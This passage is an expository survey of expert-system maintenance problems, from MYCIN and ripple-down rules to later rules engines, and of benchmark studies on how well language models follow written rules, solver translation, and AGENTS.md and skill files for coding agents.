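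Suppose someone hands you one of three urns at random. Urn 1 contains equal numbers of black and white balls, urn 2 only white balls, and urn 3 only black ones. You draw balls one at a time, putting each back. What certainty factor should the rule "if the ball is black, then it is urn 1" have?

Heckerman and Horvitz calculate the certainty factor from a ratio, λ, which is the chance of drawing black if the urn is urn 1 divided by the chance of drawing black if it is not. When λ is at least 1, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ. On the first draw, the chance of black is 1/2 for urn 1. It is also 1/2 for the other two urns taken together, since one always gives black and the other never does. So λ is 1 and the factor is 0, which means a black ball on the first draw provides no evidence for urn 1.

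Now suppose you drew a white ball first. That rules out urn 3. If the next ball is black, it cannot have come from urn 2, so you must have urn 1. The chance of black from any other urn is now zero, so λ is infinite and the factor is 1. The same rule should have a factor of 0 or 1, depending on what else you know, but a MYCIN rule can hold only one number. Heckerman and Horvitz report that this happens whenever there are more than two competing explanations, as in nearly every real diagnosis.

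Their other example comes from the computer scientists Jin Kim and Judea Pearl. Mr. Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing. As he gets ready to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. On the way, he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary, although the report didn't mention burglars. An engineer who had written the rule "if the alarm rings, there is probably a burglar" would have to lower its number when adding a rule about earthquakes. Similarly, once the houseplant adviser has a rule that a lack of light may cause yellow leaves, yellow leaves in a dark hallway should be weaker evidence of overwatering.

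This is a serious objection to certainty factors, but a proof that the numbers are inconsistent doesn't show how often they led to bad advice. MYCIN's team had found that small changes to the numbers made little difference. Heckerman and Horvitz recommended influence diagrams, in which arrows connect propositions that affect each other, with probabilities attached. An engineer who adds earthquakes to such a diagram can see that they affect the alarm, though someone still has to supply the new probabilities.

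The objection also cannot explain XCON's problems, because it does not apply to rules that hold without uncertainty. Heckerman and Horvitz give the example that parallel lines do not intersect, which no later addition could make false. XCON's rules had no certainty factors, but they were instructions about what to do next with a half-finished configuration, and whether such an instruction is right depends a great deal on what the other rules have already done.

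### Thyroid reports and ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1, developed at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added a written interpretation to laboratory measurements of thyroid hormones. *A Simple Approach to RDR* (2010) describes it as one of the first medical expert systems in routine use. Because it was used routinely, it needed regular corrections, and making them led Paul Compton to a new explanation of why expert systems are hard to maintain.

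Compton and Jansen argue that experts explain why a decision is correct, never how they reached it, and that this justification varies with the context. A gardener who decides that a plant has been overwatered may point to the wet soil if you suspected thirst, and to the bright window if you suspected a lack of light. Each answer is accurate and sufficient in its context, but problems start when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

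Musen had also concluded that experts cannot describe their own methods, but he wanted engineers and experts to work out a good model first. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, criticises the traditional approach for expecting thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model and for giving little thought to maintenance. Compton's method, ripple-down rules, starts with almost nothing and lets the expert correct the program while it is in use. Each correction is an exception that applies only where the mistake occurred.

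Suppose the houseplant adviser has a single rule about yellow leaves in wet soil, and that somebody wrote it after seeing the overwatered rubber plant. The program stores that plant together with the rule. When the papyrus arrives from its dark hallway, the program advises no water for two weeks, and a gardener rejects this. The program then displays how the papyrus differs from the rubber plant, and the gardener chooses a difference that justifies the new advice. A few months later, another papyrus turns yellow on a sunny windowsill because nobody has fed it. The rules now look like this:

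- If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, advise no water for two weeks (stored case: the rubber plant).
  - Except that if it is a marsh plant, advise moving it to the light (stored case: the papyrus in the hallway).
    - Except that if the room is already bright, advise feeding it (stored case: the papyrus on the windowsill).
- Otherwise, if the leaves are yellow and the soil is dry, advise watering today.

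A new case starts at the top and moves down through the exceptions as long as their conditions hold, and the advice comes from the last rule that applies. The exception about marsh plants can affect only plants with yellow leaves in wet soil, since no others reach it. The advice for the rubber plant stays the same, because the gardener had to pick a feature that the rubber plant lacks. To add an exception, nobody has to read the rest of the rule base or work out which rule will act first.

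This method handles the interactions that troubled the Hubble team well, but it requires repetition. If the adviser later gets a separate rule about brown leaf tips in wet soil, that rule will need its own exception for marsh plants, because exceptions do not carry over between branches. The method also depends on somebody noticing that the advice is wrong. The first papyrus owner still gets the bad advice, and if that owner is a beginner with no gardener to check it, the second owner gets it too.

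Pathology laboratories suit the method because an expert is there to check the reports. Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a summary of the main papers, includes a later one on a pathology laboratory that used the method routinely. The pathologists there added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the system interpreted about six million cases. They added well over a hundred rules a week, compared with Michie's two. The comparison is not quite fair, because each of these rules was a small correction and the total covers several knowledge bases. The people who reported these results had also developed the method. Even so, this is the best evidence that rules can be maintained without much work, provided that each one has a fixed and limited place.

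OPAL and PROTÉGÉ had also let experts enter knowledge without programming, but only within a model that engineers had prepared. Ripple-down rules need less preparation, although someone must still decide which features of a case the program records.

### What became of the early commercial systems

The most systematic evidence on how long expert systems lasted comes from a telephone survey in *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). The survey traced an important subset of the systems listed in a catalogue of commercial applications from 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third were still thriving.

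Gill found that many expert systems had short lives, and that the most important reasons seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. The short lives were not due to poor technical performance or a failure to save money.

Two of the four reasons are closely connected with upkeep, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks that ordinary management, and not the technology, was to blame. Losing a developer matters much more if nobody else can work out what the rules are for, and Digital's engineers had needed a year to take over a program that was doing well. A manager might reasonably call such a case a staffing problem, while an engineer would blame an unreadable rule base, and Gill's categories cannot settle which of them is right. It is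 also hard to say whether a one-third survival rate is low without a matching figure for ordinary business programs of the same age.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight applications that they had helped develop at Nokia between 1986 and 1990. One helped engineers design radio circuits. Building a prototype from experienced engineers' design rules was relatively easy, but updating the rules became a problem. The engineers kept using the program's graphical interface to draw circuits long after its design rules were gone. Users of a project-planning program likewise preferred to move tasks around by hand and made little use of its automatic scheduling.

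Another of the eight, MATIAS, helped a Finnish bank decide on loans to farmers. Most of the knowledge in its few thousand rules already existed in documents about loan policy, so tacit knowledge can't have been the main difficulty. The rule base was still hard to check and maintain. By contrast, a program for configuring telephone exchanges handled several hundred deliveries and went out of use only when that business declined. Its users mostly copied an earlier configuration and modified it. Nurminen and his colleagues chose applications that had been successful, so their study probably understates how often systems were abandoned because of upkeep.

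### Rules in later software

Defenders of expert systems can point out that the technique has stayed in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. But published descriptions usually appear when a system is new, so they are better evidence that companies could build such systems than that they could keep them in use. *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the reasons the expert-system industry failed, but notes that its central technology is what people now call a rules engine. Banks and insurers use these engines to apply their policies, tax programs apply rules that people have written from the tax code, and hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, a job MYCIN's rule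 about tetracycline could do.

These uses avoid much of what made XCON difficult. A drug warning usually depends on a few facts about the patient rather than on a thousand earlier steps, so an engineer can change it without affecting many others. Because the doctor still makes the decision, a missing exception often causes only brief annoyance, although doctors who see too many pointless warnings start to ignore them. Business and tax rules mostly come from written policies, so a maintainer can look up why a rule exists and often knows in advance when it will change.

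The survival of these systems shows that some rule bases are worth maintaining, but not that maintaining them is cheap. A company that sells tax software has to revise it whenever the law changes, just as British Coal would have had to revise its system for compensation claims. But the software company can spread the cost over a very large number of customers.

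## Do language models follow rules given to them in English?

An expert system's inference engine applies any rule in its knowledge base whose conditions hold. A language model given the same rule in English may overlook it, confuse it with a similar one or draw the wrong conclusion from it. RuleTaker, a model built by Clark and colleagues, correctly answered about 99% of questions about small sets of English rules, which suggested that such mistakes might be rare. Two years later, researchers in Los Angeles found that a model could score nearly as well without learning to reason.

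### High scores without reasoning

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used simpler problems than RuleTaker's. Each problem gives facts about Alice (she is smart), rules (if she is smart, then she is evil), and a statement to judge true or false. A problem has up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and the proofs are up to six rules deep.

The model was BERT, a small transformer even by the standards of 2022. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's adjustable numbers by hand so that each layer carries out one step of forward chaining. With those values, BERT solves every problem up to ten steps deep, so it is large enough for the task.

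They then trained BERT on example problems, which they generated in two ways. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the answers-first method, they chose at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem of this type, but in different proportions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

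| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A program that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both kinds of problem, because the logic is the same. Training BERT on a mixture of the two didn't solve this. It got at least 95.6% right at every depth on new problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% at depth 6 on problems made with a slightly changed version of the answers-first method.

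BERT had evidently learned statistical shortcuts, including using the number of rules to predict whether a statement was true. Adding a rule to one of these problems can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement is more likely to be true when there are many rules. In the rules-first problems, about half the statements were true when there were 38 rules and 93% when there were 80, so a model can do quite well by counting the rules.

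To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a rules-first set in which the number of rules, up to 80, could not be used to predict the answer. At depth 6, the original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set. A model trained on the new set got 68.1% of the deepest answers-first problems right, up from 57.3%. Counting rules was clearly one of several shortcuts. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer. Removing several of these clues at once requires a huge number of problems, and balancing just one combination of three features would have meant generating at least 55 times as many.

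People don't write rules the way a generator does, so a high score on generated problems is weak evidence that a model can follow rules people write. This difference probably explains RuleTaker's trouble with the circuit rules. But BERT learned the task entirely from one kind of artificial problem, while later models learn from a vast range of text, so any claim that they fail too needs separate evidence.

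### Writing out each step

One response was to have the model produce a proof that people could check. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents two versions of such a model. One writes the answer and the whole proof in a single pass. The other writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule, adds it to the text, and repeats until it finds no new conclusions. The second version performs forward chaining, with a neural network in place of the inference engine.

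They trained both versions on proofs up to three rules deep and tested them on deeper ones. These are the percentages correct under the closed-world assumption.

| Depth | Answers, single pass | Answers, step by step | Proofs, single pass | Proofs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The step-by-step version stays much more accurate on long chains because each step is about as hard as the last. It also did better on the hand-written rules about birds and circuits, answering 97.0% of questions correctly rather than 85.5%. It could still be using shortcuts, since it also learned from generated problems, but a reader can now find the line where it made a mistake.

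A proof written in a single pass may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Tafjord and colleagues therefore checked each step by asking the model about it separately, giving it only the sentences that the step cited. At depth 5, only 13.8% of the single-pass proofs were correct and passed this check.

The step-by-step method is wasteful because the model derives everything that follows from the text before it looks for the statement it was asked about. Each conclusion also makes the text longer, and the model could read only about 512 tokens at a time.

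### Handing the logic to a solver

The other response was to have the language model translate the text into logic and leave the reasoning to a conventional program, a solver. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a different solver for each type of problem. For chains of if-then rules, it used Pyke, an expert-system engine that chains forward and backward. The language model thus did the translation that knowledge engineers used to do, while the inference engine still did the reasoning. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a theorem prover, had the model translate each problem ten times, and took the most common answer.

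Clark and colleagues avoided translating English into formal logic in 2020 because few systems could do it reliably. By 2023 GPT-4 could, at least for artificial text. On problems from the ProofWriter collection, 99% of its translations in Logic-LM ran without error. LINC with GPT-4 got 98.3% of the answers right, 26 percentage points more than GPT-4 did when reasoning step by step in English.

Text written by people was harder to translate. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, only 32.6% of the translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. When Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 for correction, 39.8% ran, but the share of those that were right fell to 58.8%. Error messages help fix formulas that break the rules of the notation, but the solver reports no error when a valid formula has the wrong meaning.

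Olausson and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 182 reasoning problems written by experts. GPT-4 got 75.3% right in English and 72.5% by translation with LINC, a difference that could easily be chance, but the two methods made different mistakes. When LINC answered "true" or "false" it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for reasoning in English. But it identified only 60% of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75%, because it more often answered "uncertain". Translation tends to lose information, and a prover cannot reach a conclusion if a premise it needs is missing. MacCartney and Manning had similarly described the logic-based systems of 2007 as precise but brittle.

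### One papyrus, two methods

A small problem about the papyrus illustrates how each method can fail. The text has four sentences:

1. If a plant has yellow leaves and wet soil and is not a marsh plant, its roots are short of air.
2. A plant whose roots are short of air needs a dry spell.
3. Papyrus is a marsh plant.
4. The owner's plant is a papyrus with yellow leaves, in soggy compost.

To decide whether the plant needs a dry spell, a model reasoning in English should write that soggy compost is wet soil, that the plant is a marsh plant, and that sentence 1 therefore does not apply. Nothing else supports the claim that it needs one, so the answer is no under the closed-world assumption.

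The model may instead overlook sentence 3 and write that the roots are short of air, citing sentences 1 and 4. Checking that step against the cited sentences won't expose the mistake, because neither classifies papyrus as a marsh plant. Confirming that a fact is missing requires searching the whole text, and Tafjord and colleagues acknowledged that their check covers such steps only partly. A model may also apply a rule backwards. In the LINC experiment, GPT-4 was given the premises that students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work and that Mike must apply, and it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa.

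A good translation of the four sentences, with p for the owner's plant and ¬ for "not", is:

- yellow(x) ∧ wet(x) ∧ ¬marsh(x) ⇒ short-of-air(x)
- short-of-air(x) ⇒ dry-spell(x)
- papyrus(x) ⇒ marsh(x)
- papyrus(p), yellow(p), wet(p)

The solver derives marsh(p), so the first rule does not apply and the answer is no. The solver will always apply the exception, but its answer depends completely on the translation. If the model writes soggy(p) instead of wet(p), no rule matches, and the owner of an overwatered rubber plant would get no advice either.

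A worse mistake is to translate sentence 3 as marsh(papyrus), as if "papyrus" were the name of one plant. GPT-4 made a similar mistake about the eastern wild turkey in Logic-LM. The formula is valid, but the solver can't connect it with p, so under the closed-world assumption it treats p as an ordinary plant and recommends the dry spell, which may kill the plant. LINC's prover does not make that assumption and would answer "uncertain". This probably helps explain why LINC was so seldom wrong when it gave a definite answer. An advice system usually has to rely on defaults, so it would lose much of this protection against wrong answers.

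### Baggage fees, basketball contracts and tax

Real rulebooks are longer than these examples, and their exceptions matter more. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on an American airline's baggage fees, the National Basketball Association's rules on contracts and trades, and US income tax. It has 95 rules, averaging nearly 400 tokens each, and 816 problems at three levels of difficulty. For each problem, the model receives the case and the rules for that field.

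OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model of late 2024, solved 72% of the easiest tax problems and 19% of the hardest without a worked example. On baggage problems, it solved 54% of the easiest and 21% of the hardest. GPT-4o solved 42% of the easiest tax problems and none of the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues also measured what percentage of the necessary rules a model used, and what percentage of the rules it used it applied correctly. These are the results on the hardest problems.

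| Model (2024) | Field | Necessary rules used | Used rules applied correctly | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baggage | 54.8 | 81.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Tax | 90.8 | 94.5 | 0 |
| o1-preview | Baggage | 85.5 | 95.8 | 21 |
| o1-preview | Tax | 97.6 | 91.4 | 19 |

The final scores are so low because one mistake makes the answer wrong, and the small chance of a mistake at each step adds up, as it does in Cyc's long chains of inference.

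On baggage, both models made more errors by overlooking rules than by misapplying them. One bag measured 64 inches, over the limit of 62, and weighed 98 pounds. The fees were $30 for size and $200 for weight, and the rules required only the higher of the two. Models often added them and charged $230. In the basketball rules, several exceptions sound alike but apply to teams in different financial positions, and models picked the wrong one.

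A model can also choose the right rule and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one tax case, a model correctly decided to take 24% of $146,144, but wrote $35,094.56 instead of $35,074.56. Software can fix much of this. Scores rose substantially when the models wrote and ran a short program, though the scores were still far from perfect.

Overlooked rules are the more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace an inference engine. Models most often missed rules that apply only under particular conditions, such as the one about charging the higher fee. Builders of expert systems struggled to think of such exceptions. Here someone had written the exception down, and the model still missed it. An inference engine would have tested the rule's conditions on every bag.

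### The same tax cases two years later

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026), Xiao and Cai gave the 300 tax problems to three newer models. They also found 27 wrong answers in the answer key. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted.

| Model | Year | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no worked example | 2024 | 16.3 | |
| o1-preview, no worked example | 2024 | 39.7 | |
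| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 69.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

Zhou and colleagues computed the answer key with a program written from the tax instructions, and the key contained errors. Under one instruction, the taxpayer subtracts one line from another and enters zero if the result is zero or less. The program left out the step of entering zero, so in one case it carried −1,090 forward and arrived at a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703.

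After the correction, 61 more of the models' answers counted as right, and in 48 of those the models had explicitly applied the instruction about zero. The formal version of the rules had left out an exception that models reading the English applied. Such omissions can happen even though an engine cannot overlook a rule in its knowledge base, because the person who writes the knowledge base can leave a rule out.

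Xiao and Cai found a bigger error in another tax test, whose scoring program deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. When they fixed this and a fault in how the program marked answers of zero, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. The test is not strict, since it accepts answers within about 10%, but some of the reported weakness of language models at following rules evidently came from faulty tests.

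### Long chains and scattered facts

RuleArena's cases each fit into a short description. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) made the task more realistic by spreading the facts of each case over several files, such as spreadsheets, logs and messages. Its 240 tasks cover six fields, including tax, government procurement and database administration, and a model can search the files and run programs.

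GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of the eleven models tested, scored 62.5 out of 100 for identifying the rules a task required, 60.4 for solving the task when given those rules, and 55.3 for doing both. On the last two measures, a wrong answer scores zero and a right one scores up to 100, depending on how highly another language model rates the reasoning. GPT-6.1-Sol therefore got at least 55% of the complete tasks right, and probably more. The test excluded Anthropic's models and GPT-6-Astra, which the team used to write the scenarios, so these scores are not an upper limit on what models could do at the time.

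Scores fell as the chains got longer. The eleven models averaged 62.3 on complete tasks when the longest chain had at most one link between rules, and 26.4 when it had five or more. But length cannot explain all of the variation, because the tax tasks had longer chains than the procurement tasks (3.7 links on average against 2.4), yet GPT-6.1-Sol scored 85.9 on tax and 26.9 on procurement. Perhaps the models' training data included much more about income tax than about procurement.

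Yuan and colleagues traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures to the first decisive mistake. In 54.9% of them, the model had found the relevant evidence but chosen the wrong set of rules. Yet supplying the right rules raised the score by only about five points, presumably because many of those tasks would have gone wrong later anyway.

One of the later mistakes came from a fantasy game in which a protective ward is used up the first time it is triggered. GPT-6.1-Sol kept track of this. Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule but kept treating the ward as active, and the error carried through the events that followed. An engine that deletes the fact "the ward is active" would not make this mistake.

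GPT-6 Luna got 87% of RuleArena's tax cases right but scored only 43.3 on RuleTrek's complete tax tasks. The two tests are scored differently, but following rules is clearly much easier when somebody has already collected the relevant rules and facts.

### Irrelevant rules and wrong statements

Irrelevant rules slow an inference engine without changing its conclusions, but they can change a language model's answer. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that irrelevant rules significantly lowered the models' scores. In May 2026, *Beyond Similarity* reported that DeepSeek-V4 still did better on 156 of the basketball problems with a selection of about 20 rules than with all 195. Even with the selection, it got only 44.2% completely right.

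Letting the model look up rules as it needs them gives mixed results. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues tried this with legal statutes in *DAR* (June 2026). The method improved on the best previous results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical problems and used far more text.

Wrong statements can do more harm than irrelevant ones. Xiao and Cai gave their three models 69 cases about how much of a couple's property the law protects from creditors. All three models got every case right when they were given only the law and the facts. The original test also supplied intermediate amounts as if they were solved steps, and some of these were too low. With those amounts included, Haiku 5.5 got 50 cases right, GPT-6 Luna 66 and Gemma 4 65, even though they were still given the law. Wrong intermediate conclusions could cause the same problem in step-by-step reasoning, because each conclusion a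 model writes becomes part of the text it uses for the next step.

Reordering a policy's rules can also change a model's answer, according to 2024 work cited in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026). The paper's own experiment changed only the wording of the questions, so it provides no newer figure for the effect of rule order.

It is also uncertain how well models follow rules that contradict what they learned in training. RuleTaker accepted the sentence "Plastic is a metal", but that was a single demonstration with a small model. Real rulebooks are a poor test of this because a model may have already read the same or similar rules. If a company changes an old, widely published rule, a high score on RuleArena may not indicate how well a model will follow the new one.

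### Solver or model?

Nair and colleagues tested a way of using a solver without translating the rules again for every case. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each rulebook into logic once. A smaller model then only had to extract the facts from each question, and a solver worked out the answer. In their August 2026 results, three of the four smaller models got between 94% and 100% of RuleArena's baggage problems right this way. None got more than 38% right when it answered directly from the rules.

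The method also stayed accurate under six kinds of rewording, including distracting and misleading remarks. GPT-OSS-120B got 98% of the reworded baggage questions right with the solver and 27% without it. This comparison overstates the solver's advantage, because the answers without the solver averaged about 65 tokens, which leaves little room to work through several bags, and the models were not the strongest available.

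On the tax cases, the solver method scored 31% with all four models. The identical scores suggest that the fault was in the translated rules, which all four shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. The newer models that Xiao and Cai tested scored 65 to 80% on the same 300 cases by reading the rules in English. Both studies used the same uncorrected answer key, though Nair and colleagues required an exact match.

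Translation exposed an ambiguity in the baggage rules. They do not specify which of several bags should travel free, and in 94 of 300 cases the solver found more than one permissible answer. Nair and colleagues had it choose the cheapest. A model answering in English may make such a choice without anyone noticing.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) made a broader comparison, using models from 2025 on especially hard cases. The models either answered directly or wrote the rules and facts as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The scores are out of 100.

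| Task and model | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees, o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Amount of tax, o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Amount of tax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions, o3 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

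With only 80 baggage cases and about 30 of each tax type, small differences mean little, but some of the differences are very large. Programs were far better for baggage when the model had examples to imitate, and much worse for yes-or-no questions about tax. Many of the failed programs ran without reporting an error but gave a wrong answer.

A program can give the right answer even when it translates the law incorrectly. Xiao and Cai examined one of the reference programs published with DeonticBench, written for the case of a taxpayer named Alice who supports her father. The law allowed $2,000 for each of them. The program counted the father twice and left Alice out, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000. It would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependants.

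By late 2026, language models could apply a moderately long rulebook to a clearly described case most of the time. That is not reliable enough to replace an inference engine where every exception must be applied correctly in every case. But the engine is reliable only if the rules are translated correctly for it, and a translation error affects every case that depends on the mistranslated rule. It makes sense to translate fixed, heavily used rules such as baggage fees once, have people check the result, and use the language model only to read each customer's question. A solver adds little when the rules require judgement. Nair and colleagues also tested the models on a workplace conduct policy with simple rules, such as not working under the influence of drugs, and the models scored between 93% and 97% with or without the solver.

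## Does writing knowledge in English remove the bottleneck and the upkeep?

Even if a language model applied every English rule correctly, somebody would still have to write the rules and correct them when the field changed. Both jobs should be easier in English. A nurse who finds a mistake in a ward's guidelines can fix the sentence without learning a notation or waiting for a knowledge engineer, and a hospital can use its existing guidelines as they are. The model also has a lot of background knowledge, so nobody has to enter the fact that papyrus is a marsh plant.

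A manual written in English can still be unreliable. It usually sets out the official method, which may be a reconstruction that experts teach but do not follow. Its sentences can be ambiguous, and a rule on page 3 can contradict one on page 300 for years without anyone noticing.

A program can search for contradictions if the rules are in formal notation. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, proposed tools for this as part of their work with British Coal. Suppose one rule states that a papyrus needs wet soil, and another that a papyrus must not have wet soil. Strictly, these rules are consistent, but together they imply that nothing is a papyrus:

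(P ⇒ Q) and (P ⇒ ¬Q) together give ¬P.

Bench-Capon and Coenen called this a soft inconsistency. A program can derive it, but only someone who knows that papyruses exist can recognise the mistake. Another of their tools would list every rule that a change to a definition might affect. To make either check on an English manual, a person or a model has to read all of it with that question in mind.

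### The British Nationality Act as a program

Law is a good place to look at these costs because its rules already exist as text. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of most of the *British Nationality Act 1981* into a Prolog program. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without a lawyer's help. The complete program had about 500 rules, which would have taken nearly five years to write at Michie's rate of two rules a week.

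The problem of getting knowledge out of an expert was "almost entirely absent", as Sergot and colleagues put it. But they had to make a surprising number of decisions about what the text meant. Under the Act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled in the country. Their first version of the part about citizen parents was roughly this:

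- Person p is a British citizen if
  - p's birth took place in the UK on day d,
  - the Act was already in force on day d,
  - q is p's parent, and
  - q held British citizenship on day d.

The team had to revise this version to handle later sections, though it looks like a faithful copy. One of those sections concerns children who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)", so the program had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen. It also had to record when the person became a citizen, which the Act does not specify, so the team assumed it was at birth.

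The team also had to change every rule that used the word "parent". They had first defined a parent as a mother or a father. But under section 50 a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry. Whether one person is another's parent therefore depends on the date.

Babies found abandoned were even harder to handle. The Act presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that such a baby was born in the UK to a parent who qualifies. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats anything it cannot prove as false. When both parents are unknown, it cannot prove that either qualifies, so it denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the drafters intended. The team avoided this by having the program display questions about the parents' status only after somebody had identified both of them.

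Someone who applies the English text directly escapes some of these decisions but not others.

| Question | What the team did | What remains for a reader of the English |
|---|---|---|
| When does an abandoned baby become a citizen? | Chose the day of discovery, although the wording suggests birth | The same choice, in any case that turns on the date |
| Who counts as a parent? | Made parenthood depend on the date and changed the rules | No rewriting, but the reader has to find sections 47, 48 and 50 |
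| What follows if both parents are unknown? | Replaced a double negative with questions to the user | Very little, since the wording is clear |
| Would someone have become a citizen "but for his having died"? | Wrote a separate set of rules for people who had died | Working out which conditions the drafters meant to waive |
| Is the applicant of good character? | Gave a qualified answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character" | Somebody has to judge |
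| What if an abandoned baby's parents turn up and do not qualify? | Pointed out that the Act makes no provision for this | The same gap |

Writing the rules in English removes the difficulties that came from Prolog, such as the double negative. Most of the questions about what the law means remain, but they are answered at a different time. Sadri had to settle on one definition of a parent, write it down and apply it to everybody. A language model that reads the Act for each applicant has to interpret it each time, possibly differently, and an official may never learn that other interpretations were possible.

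The reduction in upkeep is clearer. Once their program had hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck", because it depended on whether they had happened to choose a convenient concept at the start. A reader of English needs only the amended text. But somebody has to produce that text, and for law this is a separate job. A 2020 consolidated copy of the *British Nationality Act 1981* carries a notice that its editors had not yet entered all the changes, and a note that a 1983 Act about the Falkland Islands extends it.

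### Instructions for coding agents

Programmers now maintain many small knowledge bases in English for coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them read and edit a project's files and run programs. An agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so programmers write an instruction file for it to read first, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. By early 2026, more than 60,000 public projects had such a file.

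Context files such as AGENTS.md seem to do little to help coding agents succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered the success rate slightly and raised the cost by 20 to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect in 288 runs with two agents, and could rule out an effect of more than 10 to 15 percentage points.

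The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. Khatri found that agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which no description of the project would have fixed. Both experiments also measured success by whether tests passed, so they would not capture much of the benefit of a rule about which library a team prefers.

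Another kind of file, called a skill, describes how to do a type of task, such as processing a scientific signal, and may come with scripts and examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written or selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models presumably know most of the methods already. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a typical skill, because the team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

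Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting. This lowered their success by 8 to 12 points compared with having no skills, while the human-selected skills raised it by 18 to 25. Some of the agents' skills contained errors stated with confidence, some went unused, and writing them took effort away from the task. If the models could supply all the background knowledge themselves, their own skills should have helped at least a little, so for these tasks the useful knowledge still had to come from someone who had it. Expert systems had the same bottleneck, although an expert can now supply the knowledge by writing a few pages of prose.

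Putting an expert's prose into a more structured form can lose some of what the expert put in. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), skills raised a small model's success rate on 40 tasks from 26.7% to 42.5%, but more structured versions of the skills raised it only to 29.2%. A larger model's success rate was also lower with the structured versions, at 55.8% compared with 64.2%. With so few tasks, the true differences could be much smaller.

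### Why the files grow

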